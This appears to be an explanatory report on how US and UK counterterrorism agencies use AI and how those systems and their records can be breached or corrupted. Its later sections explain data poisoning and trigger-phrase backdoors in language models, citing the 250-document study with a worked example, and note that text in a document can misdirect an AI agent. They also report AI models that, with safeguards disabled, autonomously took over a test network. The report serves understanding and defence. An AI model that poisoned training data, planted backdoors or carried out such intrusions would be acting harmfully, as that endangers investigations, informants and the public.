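# Security of AI systems used in counterterrorism, and what a breach does to investigations

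## What AI do counterterrorism agencies use, and what needs protecting?

Counterterrorism is the work of finding people who plan political or ideological violence, stopping them and bringing them to trial. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads this work in the United States, while the police and intelligence agencies share it in Britain. These agencies collect far more material than their staff can read, so they use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort tips, match faces, translate messages, search seized phones and connect scattered records. Securing these systems means keeping outsiders from reading, altering, copying or disabling them, or feeding them misleading inputs.

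Most public knowledge of these tools comes from government inventories, officials' speeches and a few released emails. These sources can show that a tool exists and roughly what it does, but rarely how well it works.

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Training adjusts the model until its answers fit those examples. It produces a long list of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A triage model scores incoming tips or files so that people read the most urgent first. A language model can summarise text, translate it or answer questions. With retrieval, it searches a store of documents and answers from what it finds.

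### One inquiry, from tip to trial

In a hypothetical case, a shopkeeper phones the FBI about Marsh, a regular customer who has praised a recent attack and keeps asking when the street market is busiest.

The call reaches the National Threat Operations Center in West Virginia, where the FBI takes tips from the public. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the center received an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, on everything from theft to terrorism, with more than 7,000 on one day. According to FBI Director Kash Patel, AI tools transcribe the call, draft a summary of the threat, compare it with other open threats in the bureau's database and assign a "lead value" that brings the most likely threats to the examiners' attention (Washington Examiner, *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*, 2026).

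The lead value is the best-documented piece of AI in counterterrorism. The Department of Justice, the FBI's parent department, described it in its 2023 inventory of AI uses. A model takes the synopsis of a call or the text of an electronic tip and estimates the probability that the tip will lead to an outcome such as a referral to a partner agency or an entry in Guardian, the FBI's threat-tracking system. The model was trained on the work of earlier tip reviewers, so it has learned which tips they found worth pursuing, which isn't quite the same as which tips are dangerous. The score for a call also depends on the synopsis. If the summary of the shopkeeper's call leaves out the market, the score can't reflect it, and in 2026 another model may have written that summary.

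It is less clear than officials suggest whether a person reads everything. In an earlier inventory, the Department of Justice wrote that the highest-scoring tips go first in the queue for human review, which implies that people review the rest later. Cynthia Kaiser, then an FBI cyber official, said in 2024 that a model instead checks tips after a person has dealt with them, to catch what the person missed. But for social media posts directed to the FBI, the volume is so high that only posts scoring above a set threshold go forward, according to the 2023 inventory.

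The FBI knew early that a score threshold could screen out tips it should keep. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* includes an email from September 2019, when the scoring software was already running on the bureau's servers. In it, an FBI IT specialist warned colleagues that two tips in a small sample "would have been closed in the new workflow" and expected more such cases once the system went live. The bureau blacked out how it had marked those two tips, along with a section on scores, so outsiders cannot work out how often this happens.

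Suppose the shopkeeper's call scores high. The centre passes it to a field office, and agents open an assessment, the stage at which they decide whether there is anything to investigate. Software that links records can help them find out who Marsh is and whom he knows. The most striking example in the 2023 inventory is CopLink X, listed as a tool of the ATF, the federal firearms agency. It searches about a billion documents from around 2,000 state and local agencies for associations between people and places. These include arrest records, prison visitor logs, traffic citations and number-plate readings.

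Agents have also scored suspects directly. The Intercept's *48 questions the FBI uses* (2017) draws on an FBI document about a survey that agents filled in on terrorism cases. A statistical comparison with past cases turned the answers into scores from 0 to 100, including one for how likely a person was to carry out a violent act. The method is old, and closer to an insurer's risk table than to a modern language model. But once such a score is in the file, it affects how the next agent reads everything else.

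If a shop camera caught Marsh's face, agents can submit the image to the FBI's Next Generation Identification system. The system returns a ranked list of candidate photographs, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*, and under FBI policy the list is only a lead, never probable cause (the legal standard for an arrest). Face and fingerprint matching is also one of the few areas where outsiders measure performance. Wilkinson reported in FedScoop that the bureau will require any vendor of matching algorithms to have published test results from NIST, the US standards institute.

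Suppose the assessment turns up enough for a full investigation. Agents watch Marsh and recruit a member of his online chat group as a human source, a person who secretly gives information to an agency. People still do much of the investigating at this stage. The Department of Justice's *FBI Disrupts Alleged New Year’s Eve Attack* describes a real case from December 2025 in which prosecutors relied on what a suspect had allegedly told an undercover contact online, including which grocery store he meant to attack.

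AI helps agencies analyse large volumes of video. In Biometric Update's *US law enforcement adopts AI with caution amid growing capabilities*, an FBI official described software that picks out number plates, text and objects in footage, and tracks faces to analyse movement without identifying anyone. Footage that once took nearly a year to analyse now takes about two days. Biometric Update's *FBI issues RFI on drones with real-time facial recognition, license plate readers* reports that the bureau has also asked manufacturers about drones that recognise faces and number plates, but a request for information doesn't prove that anyone is flying them.

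Marsh's chat group writes partly in another language, so software translates the messages first. Patel puts the accuracy of current models at 80%, which lets linguists "home in on the 20%" that needs a person. Unless the software reliably flags the passages it may have mistranslated, though, someone has to check the whole translation to find the errors.

Agents then arrest Marsh, take fingerprints and seize a laptop and two phones. Some people burn, cut or bite their fingertips to defeat automated matching, and Patel says a new AI detector found 34 altered fingerprint identities in 2025. For seized devices, the FBI has tools that classify images and video so that an investigator can find, for instance, every picture with a weapon in it. According to the Justice Department's 2023 entry for these tools, people review all the results, and most of the algorithms are open source and were trained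 on open datasets. Some of their behaviour therefore comes from data that the FBI neither collected nor controlled.

At trial, prosecutors have to present messages, images and testimony to a jury and account for where each came from. The tip score and the ranked list of faces mostly just explain why agents looked where they did. Translation is more closely tied to the evidence. When the FBI used Amazon's translation service on messages from ANOM, an encrypted phone network the bureau had secretly operated, it labeled every translated item, and linguists then reviewed the data for accuracy. The labels are a modest start on provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and who has changed it.

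### How many tools, and how much is secret

The FBI reported 19 AI uses for 2024. The inventory that the Justice Department posted in January 2026 listed 50 for the bureau, 27 of them for law enforcement, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*. By August the bureau had 139 approved uses, according to Katie Noyes, its chief AI officer, in FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). In October Patel said it had more than 140, in a Fox News interview that WFMD ran as *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (2026).

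The figures 50 and 139 count different things. The first is the number of uses the department published, and the second is the number internal reviewers approved, some of which may not be running yet. Each use counts as one regardless of scale, so a translation program counts the same as the scoring of tips from the entire country. Some entries were plainly added late. The three that name facial recognition have 2025 deployment dates, although reports of the FBI using it go back years. The number of uses has surely grown, but how fast is unknown.

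For security, who built the tools matters more than how many there are. Nine of the 50 uses fall into the government's "high-impact" class, and outside vendors, which the inventory doesn't name, built the systems behind eight of the nine. The department missed an April 2026 risk-management deadline for that class. Noyes said that the bureau gets its language models through several cloud providers, runs some AI on its own premises and can "plug and play" different models. In a 2024 audit, the Justice Department's inspector general reported the FBI's complaint that suppliers can embed AI in products in ways a buyer can't verify. Such AI is hard to protect because an agency may not know it is there.

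The published lists are deliberately incomplete. The Department of Justice acknowledges on its *AI Inventory* page, which covers 2024, that it withheld some information as sensitive to law enforcement, and FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* notes a similar admission for 2025. The withheld part is presumably largest for counterterrorism. The department now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI, as on its *Super Intelligence* page, so searches for "AI" may miss newer documents.

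More is publicly known about the tools European police use, because public research money paid for many of them. STARLIGHT, an EU-funded project, built or improved more than 70 AI tools for investigators, according to *Transparent, ethical AI tools making sense of massive and heterogeneous data*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research-results service. One of them, the Dark Web Monitor, collects and classifies illicit material from hidden websites and leaves uncertain cases to experts. A tool like this could have found Marsh's chat group without a shopkeeper's involvement, though CORDIS writes about illicit content in general and doesn't single out terrorism. Another, the Cyber Pattern Investigator, groups the activity logs on seized drives to reveal hidden behaviour. Others clean up audio recordings or map and forecast suspicious movements. The account comes from the project's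 own managers and covers what they built, but not how many forces use the tools every day or with what results.

British agencies disclose the least. Privacy International, a campaign group, had to rely on leaked documents, procurement requests and guarded public statements for *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026. The report concluded that intelligence agencies "appear to be" using AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that the software can "likely" map relationships, track and predict movement and identify targets. These central claims are inferences by a group that wants tighter regulation. There is firmer evidence about funding and infrastructure. In July 2025 the government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund another £330 million over four years for technologies that may include AI, and in 2021 the Financial Times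 reported a contract with Amazon Web Services to host data for the agencies. The heads of the CIA and MI6 also said in 2024 that their services use AI for summarising and for finding key information in large volumes of data. No public source gives a British figure equivalent to the FBI's 139.

### Attacks that AI is said to have stopped

Patel claims that AI has done far more than save time. According to The Jerusalem Post, he told the television presenter Sean Hannity in May 2026 that the FBI had "stopped a school massacre in North Carolina" because AI triaged a tip. He also said that a tip from private-sector partners had helped prevent a school shooting in New York.

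He didn't name the North Carolina case, but one from August 2025 fits, and Patel commented on that arrest at the time. According to the Department of Justice's *Carteret County Man Arrested After Threatening to “Shoot Up” Black Children* (2025), a man allegedly posted threats in YouTube comments on August 26 and 27, and Google reported them to the National Threat Operations Center on August 31. Google had already tied the account to an email address, phone numbers and a street address, and sheriff's deputies were at the man's door the same day, according to FOX 4's *Man who allegedly vowed to 'shoot up' preschoolers caught by FBI* (2025).

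Neither account mentions AI. A triage model may well have moved Google's report up the queue, which could save hours on a busy day. But a human examiner would also have found the report very easy to rank, because it came from a major company, described a threat to murder children, and included the suspect's address. The word "massacre" also goes beyond the record. The federal charge was for making threats, and the sheriff's office said the comments mentioned no specific preschool. The published remarks about the New York case give no name or date to check.

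Patel also wrongly claimed that AI "had no role at the Bureau" when he arrived in 2025. The tip-scoring software was running in 2019, and Paul Abbate, then the FBI's deputy director, discussed it publicly in 2024. MeriTalk reported that Abbate called the bureau's use of AI "relatively basic", and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General also found that the FBI was in the early stages of adopting it. It would be fairer to say that the FBI went from a few basic AI tools to a great many within two years.

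The FBI could settle whether AI helps stop attacks by measuring how quickly agents reached real threats with and without the scores, and how many real threats turned up among the low-scoring tips. Neither the inventories nor the officials' public accounts include either measure, so the benefit remains plausible but unmeasured.

### The AI pipeline and the three things to protect

The tools in Marsh's case form a chain called the AI pipeline. It starts with collected data, continues through training, stored records and the model, and ends with the analyst who acts on the model's output.

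The model's weights come from training on old tips and reviewers' judgments of them. Each new call becomes a transcript and then a summary, which the model scores. Other software looks up matching records, and an examiner reads the result and decides what to do. That decision goes on file and may become training data, so an examiner's mistake can affect how the model scores later tips. How often the FBI retrains its model isn't public. Some parts of this system are on the FBI's own machines, and others are with cloud providers and vendors.

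The FBI, which itself suffered intrusions in 2026, warned on December 5 that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against targets including government and law enforcement (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Security specialists sort the possible damage from such attacks by three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

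Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read an agency's records. Suppose an intruder copies the records that agents have linked to Marsh. The intruder would learn that the FBI is interested in him, and might work out from the case notes which member of the chat group is talking to the agents. Because copying the records changes nothing on the analyst's screen, Marsh could have a new phone and the source could be in danger before anyone at the bureau notices the theft. Linking records makes these databases more useful, but it also makes a breach more damaging. If a search tool joins up 2,000 agencies' files, a thief with a detective's password can search everything the detective can.

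Integrity means that data and systems are unaltered. If someone with access to the stored records changes the number plate under Marsh's name, a surveillance team follows the wrong car, and every later search returns the wrong plate as an official record. A small change to a score can also hide a threat. Where a threshold decides which posts people see, an attacker only has to lower a post's score from just above the threshold to just below it.

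Availability means that data and systems work when someone needs them. If transcription and scoring fail on a day with 7,000 tips, no secret leaks and every tip stays intact, but the tips are no longer ranked. If the centre needs 24 hours to work through them, a call that would have been scored highest and reviewed within minutes is now at a random place in the queue and waits 12 hours on average. Defenders can cause this failure themselves, because the surest way to stop a theft in progress is to switch the system off.

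Of the three, a loss of integrity is probably the hardest to recognise. The 2019 email shows that the scoring software could misjudge worthwhile tips even without an attack. An examiner who finds that the shopkeeper's call sat at the bottom of the queue for a day can't tell from the score whether someone tampered with the system or the model made a mistake.

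## Who has broken into police and intelligence systems, and how?

Intruders into police and intelligence systems have broken into databases and networks, but no attack on an AI model is publicly known. The AI tools that rank tips and link records run on these networks and draw on these databases, so an intruder who reaches the records has most of the data the AI uses without attacking the AI itself. Much of what follows comes from anonymous officials, notices to Congress that reporters have seen, and the hackers themselves, who have reasons to exaggerate.

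### The FBI's surveillance network

On February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on an unclassified system that stores surveillance data, according to Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The data came from pen registers, which log the numbers a phone calls, and trap-and-trace devices, which log the numbers that call it. Neither records what anyone says. The FBI told Congress that the system also held "personally identifiable information pertaining to subjects of FBI investigations", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations*.

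By April the bureau had established that the breach exposed phone numbers. Bloomberg Law's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) says the FBI uses the affected networks to manage wiretaps, but no public account establishes that the hackers got recorded calls or the names of human sources. Call records alone can still do plenty of harm. If Marsh's number were among them, whoever held the data would know that the FBI was watching his phone and whom he had been calling.

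The FBI told Congress that the intruders had used the infrastructure of a vendor to a commercial internet provider, according to TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. The bureau confirmed to The Hill that the access came "through a third party". If the internet provider was the FBI's own, the intruders got in through a supplier's supplier.

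Several news outlets reported that hackers linked to China were the suspects, but the FBI named nobody in its statement. On March 23 senior Justice Department officials classified the breach as a "major incident", which under federal law requires the agency to notify Congress. It is still unclear how long the intruders had been inside before February 17, how many targets' numbers they saw, and whether any of those targets were part of terrorism cases. TechRepublic noted that Fox News had placed the affected systems in the Virgin Islands, which might mean that the breach was small or only that the intruders got in through a remote location.

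### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

Surveillance data can also leak from the telephone companies that collect it. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires American carriers to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap a line. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several carriers and may have reached the systems that handle these orders.

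The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed much of this in a joint statement that November. They said the hackers stole customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The last item is the one that matters for investigations, but it is vague and could mean the list of people under surveillance or some of what the surveillance produced. The statement doesn't establish that anyone in China listened to an FBI wiretap.

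The hackers used fairly ordinary methods. Cisco's security researchers wrote in February 2025 that in most of the cases they investigated, the hackers logged in with valid stolen credentials. Allied governments said in an August 2025 advisory that the group also exploited known flaws in network equipment that already had fixes. Once inside, the group benefited from carelessly set permissions. Anne Neuberger, then a White House cyber official, said in December 2024 that a single administrator account at one carrier had access to more than 100,000 routers.

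The US government attributes the campaign to the Chinese state, and in January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company for direct involvement. The Chinese government denies the accusation. The public still doesn't know which surveillance orders the hackers saw.

### The theft of FBI staff records

In September 2026 a criminal group called ShinyHunters said it had hacked the FBI and held data on all its employees. *We Hacked the FBI* (Cox, 2026) describes a sample of the data, which included the names, addresses, phone numbers and spouses' details of 5,000 alleged agents.

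Satter and Vicens (2026), in *Exclusive-Hacked FBI data has sensitive information about employees’ intelligence roles*, found that a 5,000-line spreadsheet from the group also gave job assignments. Fourteen people worked on China and nine on Russia. Three had intelligence roles focused on Iran or Hezbollah, 18 worked in interception or other covert surveillance, and 11 worked in human intelligence, which deals with human sources. Those 11 are FBI employees, and nobody has reported informants' names in the data.

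Satter and Vicens checked the personal details of more than 22 people in the extortionists' file against credit records and earlier leaks, and matched the careers or titles of eight people with court filings, news articles or social media. That is decent evidence that the file is real, although a patient forger could have assembled a fake from the same material. Satter and Vicens couldn't confirm that all the assignments were real or up to date. The best confirmation of a breach came from the FBI. On October 9, Patel announced an arrest and said that the breach had happened "on a platform managed by a third-party vendor" (ABC News, *FBI arrests suspect in ShinyHunters hack of the bureau's jobs portal*, 2026). The platform was apparently the one behind the bureau's recruitment website. The hackers say they took two to three terabytes of data, but the true amount isn't public, and neither is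 how they got in.

The group demanded that the FBI withdraw a public advisory from May that had accused the group of, among other things, exaggerating what it had stolen. As of November 21 the group had not leaked the data, according to Sabin (2026), in *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk*, but former officials had warned that it could sell the records to other hackers or use them against agents in the field, including those undercover. Sherman (2026), in *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster*, considers the data extremely valuable to a foreign adversary, in part because it covers new hires. New agents who have not yet worked undercover may now never be able to do so safely.

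### The crime database and the ATF

The most recent case, a reported attack on the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), is also the least understood. Police officers query this database during traffic stops to learn whether a car is stolen or its driver is wanted. Cynthia Kaiser, the former FBI cyber official, told Sabin that it also holds records on suspected terrorists. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* that anonymous sources told CNN and the Associated Press that an attack took place on Thursday, November 19.

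The Associated Press based its confirmation on one unnamed source, and the FBI declined to comment at that point (ABC News, *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database*, 2026). On November 24 Patel acknowledged an active investigation but wouldn't say who was behind the hack or what they had obtained (Starks, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*, 2026). The public therefore has a date and a target, but doesn't know how the hackers got in, who they were or what they took. A string of government computer outages in the same month led to speculation about a link, but officials blamed routine upgrades and the Associated Press found no immediate sign of one.

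Sabin rightly points out that a breach of the NCIC doesn't mean that anyone copied the whole database, but some intruders wouldn't need to. A person planning an attack wants to know above all whether the police have a record of him, and he would find out from a single successful search. Tampering would be a separate danger, though there are no reports of any. An officer who gets a match must confirm it with the agency that entered the record before acting. This gives some protection against false entries but none against deleted ones, because an officer who gets no match has nothing to confirm.

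Counting the February intrusion, this was the third publicly known breach of FBI systems or data in 2026. In August, attackers used ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays, against the ATF, the firearms agency that has the CopLink X search tool. Greig reports that the ATF declared a "major incident" and said the affected system contained information about targets of investigations. It is unclear whether the attackers reached CopLink X.

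### The federal courts

Investigators also have to give secret information to courts. To search Marsh's home, agents would file an application explaining why they suspect him, and a judge would seal it. The federal judiciary has kept many such documents in its electronic filing system.

Politico reported in August 2025 that hackers had broken into that system, and the judiciary acknowledged "escalated cyberattacks" on it the next day. Politico's sources feared that the breach had exposed the identities of confidential informants in several districts, but they also said that the Justice Department keeps the identities of the witnesses at greatest risk on separate systems. No public account has established that the hackers obtained an informant's name.

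The New York Times then reported that investigators had evidence that Russia was responsible for at least part of the attack. Some of the hackers' searches were for mid-level criminal cases involving people with Russian and Eastern European surnames, which would fit a state checking on its own citizens and agents. Politico reported that the hackers used weaknesses the courts had known about since a breach in 2020.

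The courts case is also the only one of these intrusions in which hackers reportedly altered records. One of Politico's sources said that hackers had tampered with about a dozen case dockets in one district, while another knew of no tampering. Some courts responded by moving sealed criminal filings off the shared system.

### Suppliers, passwords, permissions and insiders

In both FBI breaches where the entry point is known, the intruders got in through an outside company. An agency can harden its own machines and still depend on the security of a recruitment platform or an internet provider's contractor, which it can't inspect as closely. AI adds more such companies. A tool that summarises tips may involve a cloud provider, the maker of the language model and a contractor who connected the two, and outside vendors built most of the FBI's "high-impact" AI systems. This doesn't prove that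 the AI suppliers are insecure, but it does make the February and September breaches a better guide to the risk than the strength of the FBI's own defences.

Using a stolen password requires even less skill. In May 2022 a hacker used a police officer's password to enter an intelligence portal of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the portal gave access to 16 federal databases. It was built to spare officers from having to get into each database separately, so the hacker didn't have to break into each one either. Prosecutors later charged two men, aged 19 and 25, and said one of them had used personal details to threaten a victim's family. Both pleaded guilty.

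The risk of a stolen password also grows as more people share a tool. CopLink X has about 2,000 contributing agencies. If each had just one account, with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that someone steals its password, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and a second login step such as a code or a card would lower it. But even if each agency were quite careful, someone would probably still steal a password to the shared tool every year or two.

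Overly broad permissions can expose data without a break-in. In August 2021 federal prosecutors in New York disclosed an error in the case of Virgil Griffith, a programmer accused of helping North Korea evade sanctions. The FBI had obtained data from his social media accounts under a search warrant and loaded it into a platform made by Palantir, a data-analysis company. The default setting let other FBI users see the data. Over more than a year, four employees who weren't on the case opened it.

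Palantir objected to press reports of a "glitch", saying that the software had worked as designed and that the user hadn't followed the FBI's own procedures for warrant material. That may well be correct, but a tool that shares new files with everyone unless somebody remembers to restrict them will sooner or later share a file it shouldn't. The problem was discovered by luck, when an FBI analyst on another investigation searched the platform and found Griffith's messages. Nobody suggested that the four had bad intentions, but a disloyal employee could have read the same files.

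In 2001 the FBI arrested Robert Hanssen, one of its counterintelligence agents, who had spied for Moscow on and off for two decades. He had used his genuine login to search the bureau's case database for signs that he was under suspicion, entering his name, his address and phrases such as "dead drop", the term for a hidden place where spies leave packages. The system recorded his searches, but the bureau did not examine them until it already suspected him.

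### What AI search tools and agents add

The DEA portal and the FBI's Palantir platform show the risk of letting one search reach many collections of records. A language model with retrieval adds to that risk in a few ways. This claim rests mostly on reasoning from how the tools work, because agencies don't publish their permission settings.

To answer questions quickly, a retrieval system first builds an index, a searchable copy of the documents or of numerical summaries of them. This index needs protecting as well as the original files. The system also has to check whether the analyst is allowed to see each passage it retrieves. If it searches with a master account that can read everything and then filters out restricted passages, one wrong setting removes the restriction for every user.

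Such a mistake is also harder to spot. The analyst who came across Griffith's messages could see whose they were. An AI summary might combine a restricted passage with nine permitted ones in a single paragraph, and unless it cites its sources, the reader has no reason to suspect that one sentence came from a sealed file.

A language model also helps an intruder with a stolen password. Searching older databases takes some knowledge of forms, codes and abbreviations, and they tend to return one record at a time. With a language model, the intruder can ask in plain words for every open terrorism case in a city and get a list. However, one search tool is arguably easier to guard than 16, because security staff can require strong logins at a single entrance, watch a single stream of queries and cut off a suspicious account everywhere at once. Centralising access is worthwhile if they do these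 things, but otherwise it mostly helps intruders.

A breach is more serious when it involves an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task in steps, such as opening files, running searches and drafting a report. An agent needs its own login or a user's, and the easiest way to keep it from getting stuck is to give it broad permissions. Anyone who takes control of the agent gets those permissions too. Defenders often catch a thief because an account suddenly reads far more than its owner ever does, but that alarm is of little use for an agent that may read thousands of files a night as part of its normal work. An attacker may also be able to misdirect an agent without breaking in, through text in a document it reads.

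Agencies log what their staff search for, partly to catch spies like Hanssen. A traditional log might show that an analyst looked up a number plate, but a log of questions to a language model can contain the whole theory of a case. A question such as "Could Marsh have got the money from his cousin in Leeds?" identifies the suspect and his cousin and reveals a gap in the evidence. These logs may be stored with a cloud provider. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to the internet with more than a million log entries, including users' chats.

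Foreign intelligence services have long wanted this sort of information. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that Chinese hackers who had broken into Google a few years earlier reached a database of US surveillance orders, apparently to find out which Chinese operatives the Americans were watching. An agency can't protect itself by deleting its query logs, because it needs them to catch disloyal staff. But it can store them separately from the search tool and let very few people read them.

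### Who attacks, and what they want

States are the most capable intruders and have the strongest reasons to avoid detection, so the public cases probably understate how often they succeed. They target the FBI mostly to learn which of their own people it has found. In August 2026 the United States accused Chinese state hackers of breaching the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and the Senate, among others. The group had hidden the origin of its traffic by routing it through a huge network of hijacked household and office devices, according to TechRadar's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*. Terrorism files matter most to a state that sponsors an armed group, and the state could pass what it finds to that group.

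Criminals want money, leverage or attention, so their victims usually hear from them. This makes criminal breaches easier to discover, but the stolen data can spread further because the thieves may sell it. Criminals and terrorists can also share some motives with spies. In 2018, a hacker working for the Sinaloa drug cartel tracked an FBI official in Mexico City to find the people who were talking to the bureau.

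Terrorist groups have the strongest interest in counterterrorism files, but on public evidence they have been the least successful at getting them, and none is a named suspect in the intrusions above. The closest precedent is from 2015, when Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo who sympathised with Islamic State, broke into the poorly defended server of an American online retailer. He picked out the details of about 1,300 US military and government personnel and gave them to Islamic State, which published them as a list of targets without having to attack the Pentagon. The FBI staff records could reach extremists in a similar way, through a sale or a sympathiser.

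Insiders vary the most. Hanssen was a trained professional who took money, and the four employees in the Griffith case were probably just doing their jobs. All insiders start with a valid login, so measures that keep outsiders away don't stop them. Spotting a disloyal colleague takes staff, and the FBI is short of them. Sabin cites an NPR estimate from October 2026 that the bureau's field offices had filled only 50% to 60% of their counterintelligence positions.

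### The falling cost of a break-in

This ranking of attackers depends on skill being scarce, and AI is making it less scarce. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. The institute had hardened this one and had not deliberately planted a way to break in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process.

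The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. A model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network in April, and it took about eight months from then for a model to beat a hard one.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, and no defenders were watching the network or trying to remove the intruder. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over the FBI's networks for $168, or how often such an attack would succeed against any real agency.

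Some of these test conditions also occur in real attacks. Because of the extra starting access, the test is better evidence about spreading through a network than about getting into one, but real intruders have often got their first foothold from a supplier or a stolen password. The safeguards that stop ordinary users of a commercial model do nothing against an attacker who runs a downloaded or stolen model on his own machines. Not all real networks are hardened, either. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2026 that 13 of 24 major agencies had reported significant deficiencies or worse in their information-system controls, as Sabin notes.

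The biggest gap is that no defenders were present. An alert security team might well catch a model that generates a lot of suspicious activity as it tries one approach after another. But at this price an attacker can afford many failed attempts. If only one attempt in a hundred worked against real networks, each success would cost about $17,000 in computing, a small sum for a state and one that a small extremist group could afford. Such a group would still need a capable model without safeguards and someone to interpret the stolen files, but it would no longer have to wait for a hacker like Ferizi to volunteer.

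## Can an attacker corrupt what the AI learns or the records it relies on?

An intruder who can copy an agency's files may also be able to change them, and the AI will then learn from the changed files or retrieve them and treat them as fact. Researchers have repeatedly planted hidden behaviour in AI models by adding crafted examples to the training data, but nearly all the evidence comes from experiments. Altering a stored record requires only the kind of access that intruders have already had to police and court systems, and no knowledge of AI.

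### How a few examples can change a model

To train a triage model, a program takes an old tip, has the model score it and compares the score with what a human reviewer decided. Engineers call the size of the error the loss. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this for every tip in the collection, often several times.

Data poisoning means placing false or crafted data where a model will learn from it, in order to change its behaviour. The training program can't tell which examples are false, so it tries to make the errors on all of them small at once:

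L(θ) = Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(f(x′ⱼ; θ), y′ⱼ)

θ stands for the model's weights, and f(x; θ) is the score the model gives input x. The sum over i covers the n clean examples, where xᵢ is a tip and yᵢ is the reviewer's honest verdict. The sum over j covers the m poisoned examples, where x′ⱼ is a tip the attacker wrote or altered and y′ⱼ is the verdict he wants the model to give. ℓ is the loss on one example, and L is the total loss, which training minimizes.

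Suppose the clean data include 10,000 genuine threats labeled "urgent", and an attacker adds 50 similar threats labeled "harmless". If nothing distinguishes the 50, the model can't fit both sets of labels. Its best compromise is to give such threats a 10,000/10,050 chance of being urgent, or 99.5%, so the attack has almost no effect. But if all 50 contain an odd phrase that appears nowhere else, the model can fit both sets by treating threats as urgent unless they contain the phrase. The clean examples don't counteract this, because none of them contains the phrase.

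This hidden rule is a backdoor, behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. Making a model worse at everything is harder, because the attacker's examples have to outweigh the clean ones, and people tend to notice the damage. In 2016, internet users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages within 16 hours of its launch, and Microsoft shut it down (Hershkovitz, 2026, *Data Poisoning Primer*). Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call such general damage sabotage and think that ordinary performance monitoring would catch it fairly easily. A model with a backdoor can pass the same monitoring, because the testers don't know the trigger and their test data don't contain it.

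### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Researchers used to assume so, and for a large language model that share would be a very large amount of text. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models were given more training text, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

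The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A model that learned this pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. The team measured how improbable the models' output became after the trigger. A rise of 50 on this scale means visibly degraded text, and the poisoned models' scores rose by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Under the old 0.1% assumption, an attacker would have needed about 600 times as much poisoned text.

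Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning is closer to what an agency or its supplier would do with a model it had bought. The poisoned examples taught two commercial-grade models to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed as the team raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

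The study is strong evidence about how many documents an attack needs, but weaker evidence about how much harm it could do. Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to implant, and a user would spot it at once. Teaching a model to play down one group's threats might take far more examples. The team didn't test that, or whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

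Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, said in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. It also said that the attacker's main problem is getting any document into the training data, rather than the number of documents, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The company considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the documents before the defender inspects them. That is true, but the defender of a large model has to find 250 documents among many millions without knowing what they look like.

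### A filter much like a triage model

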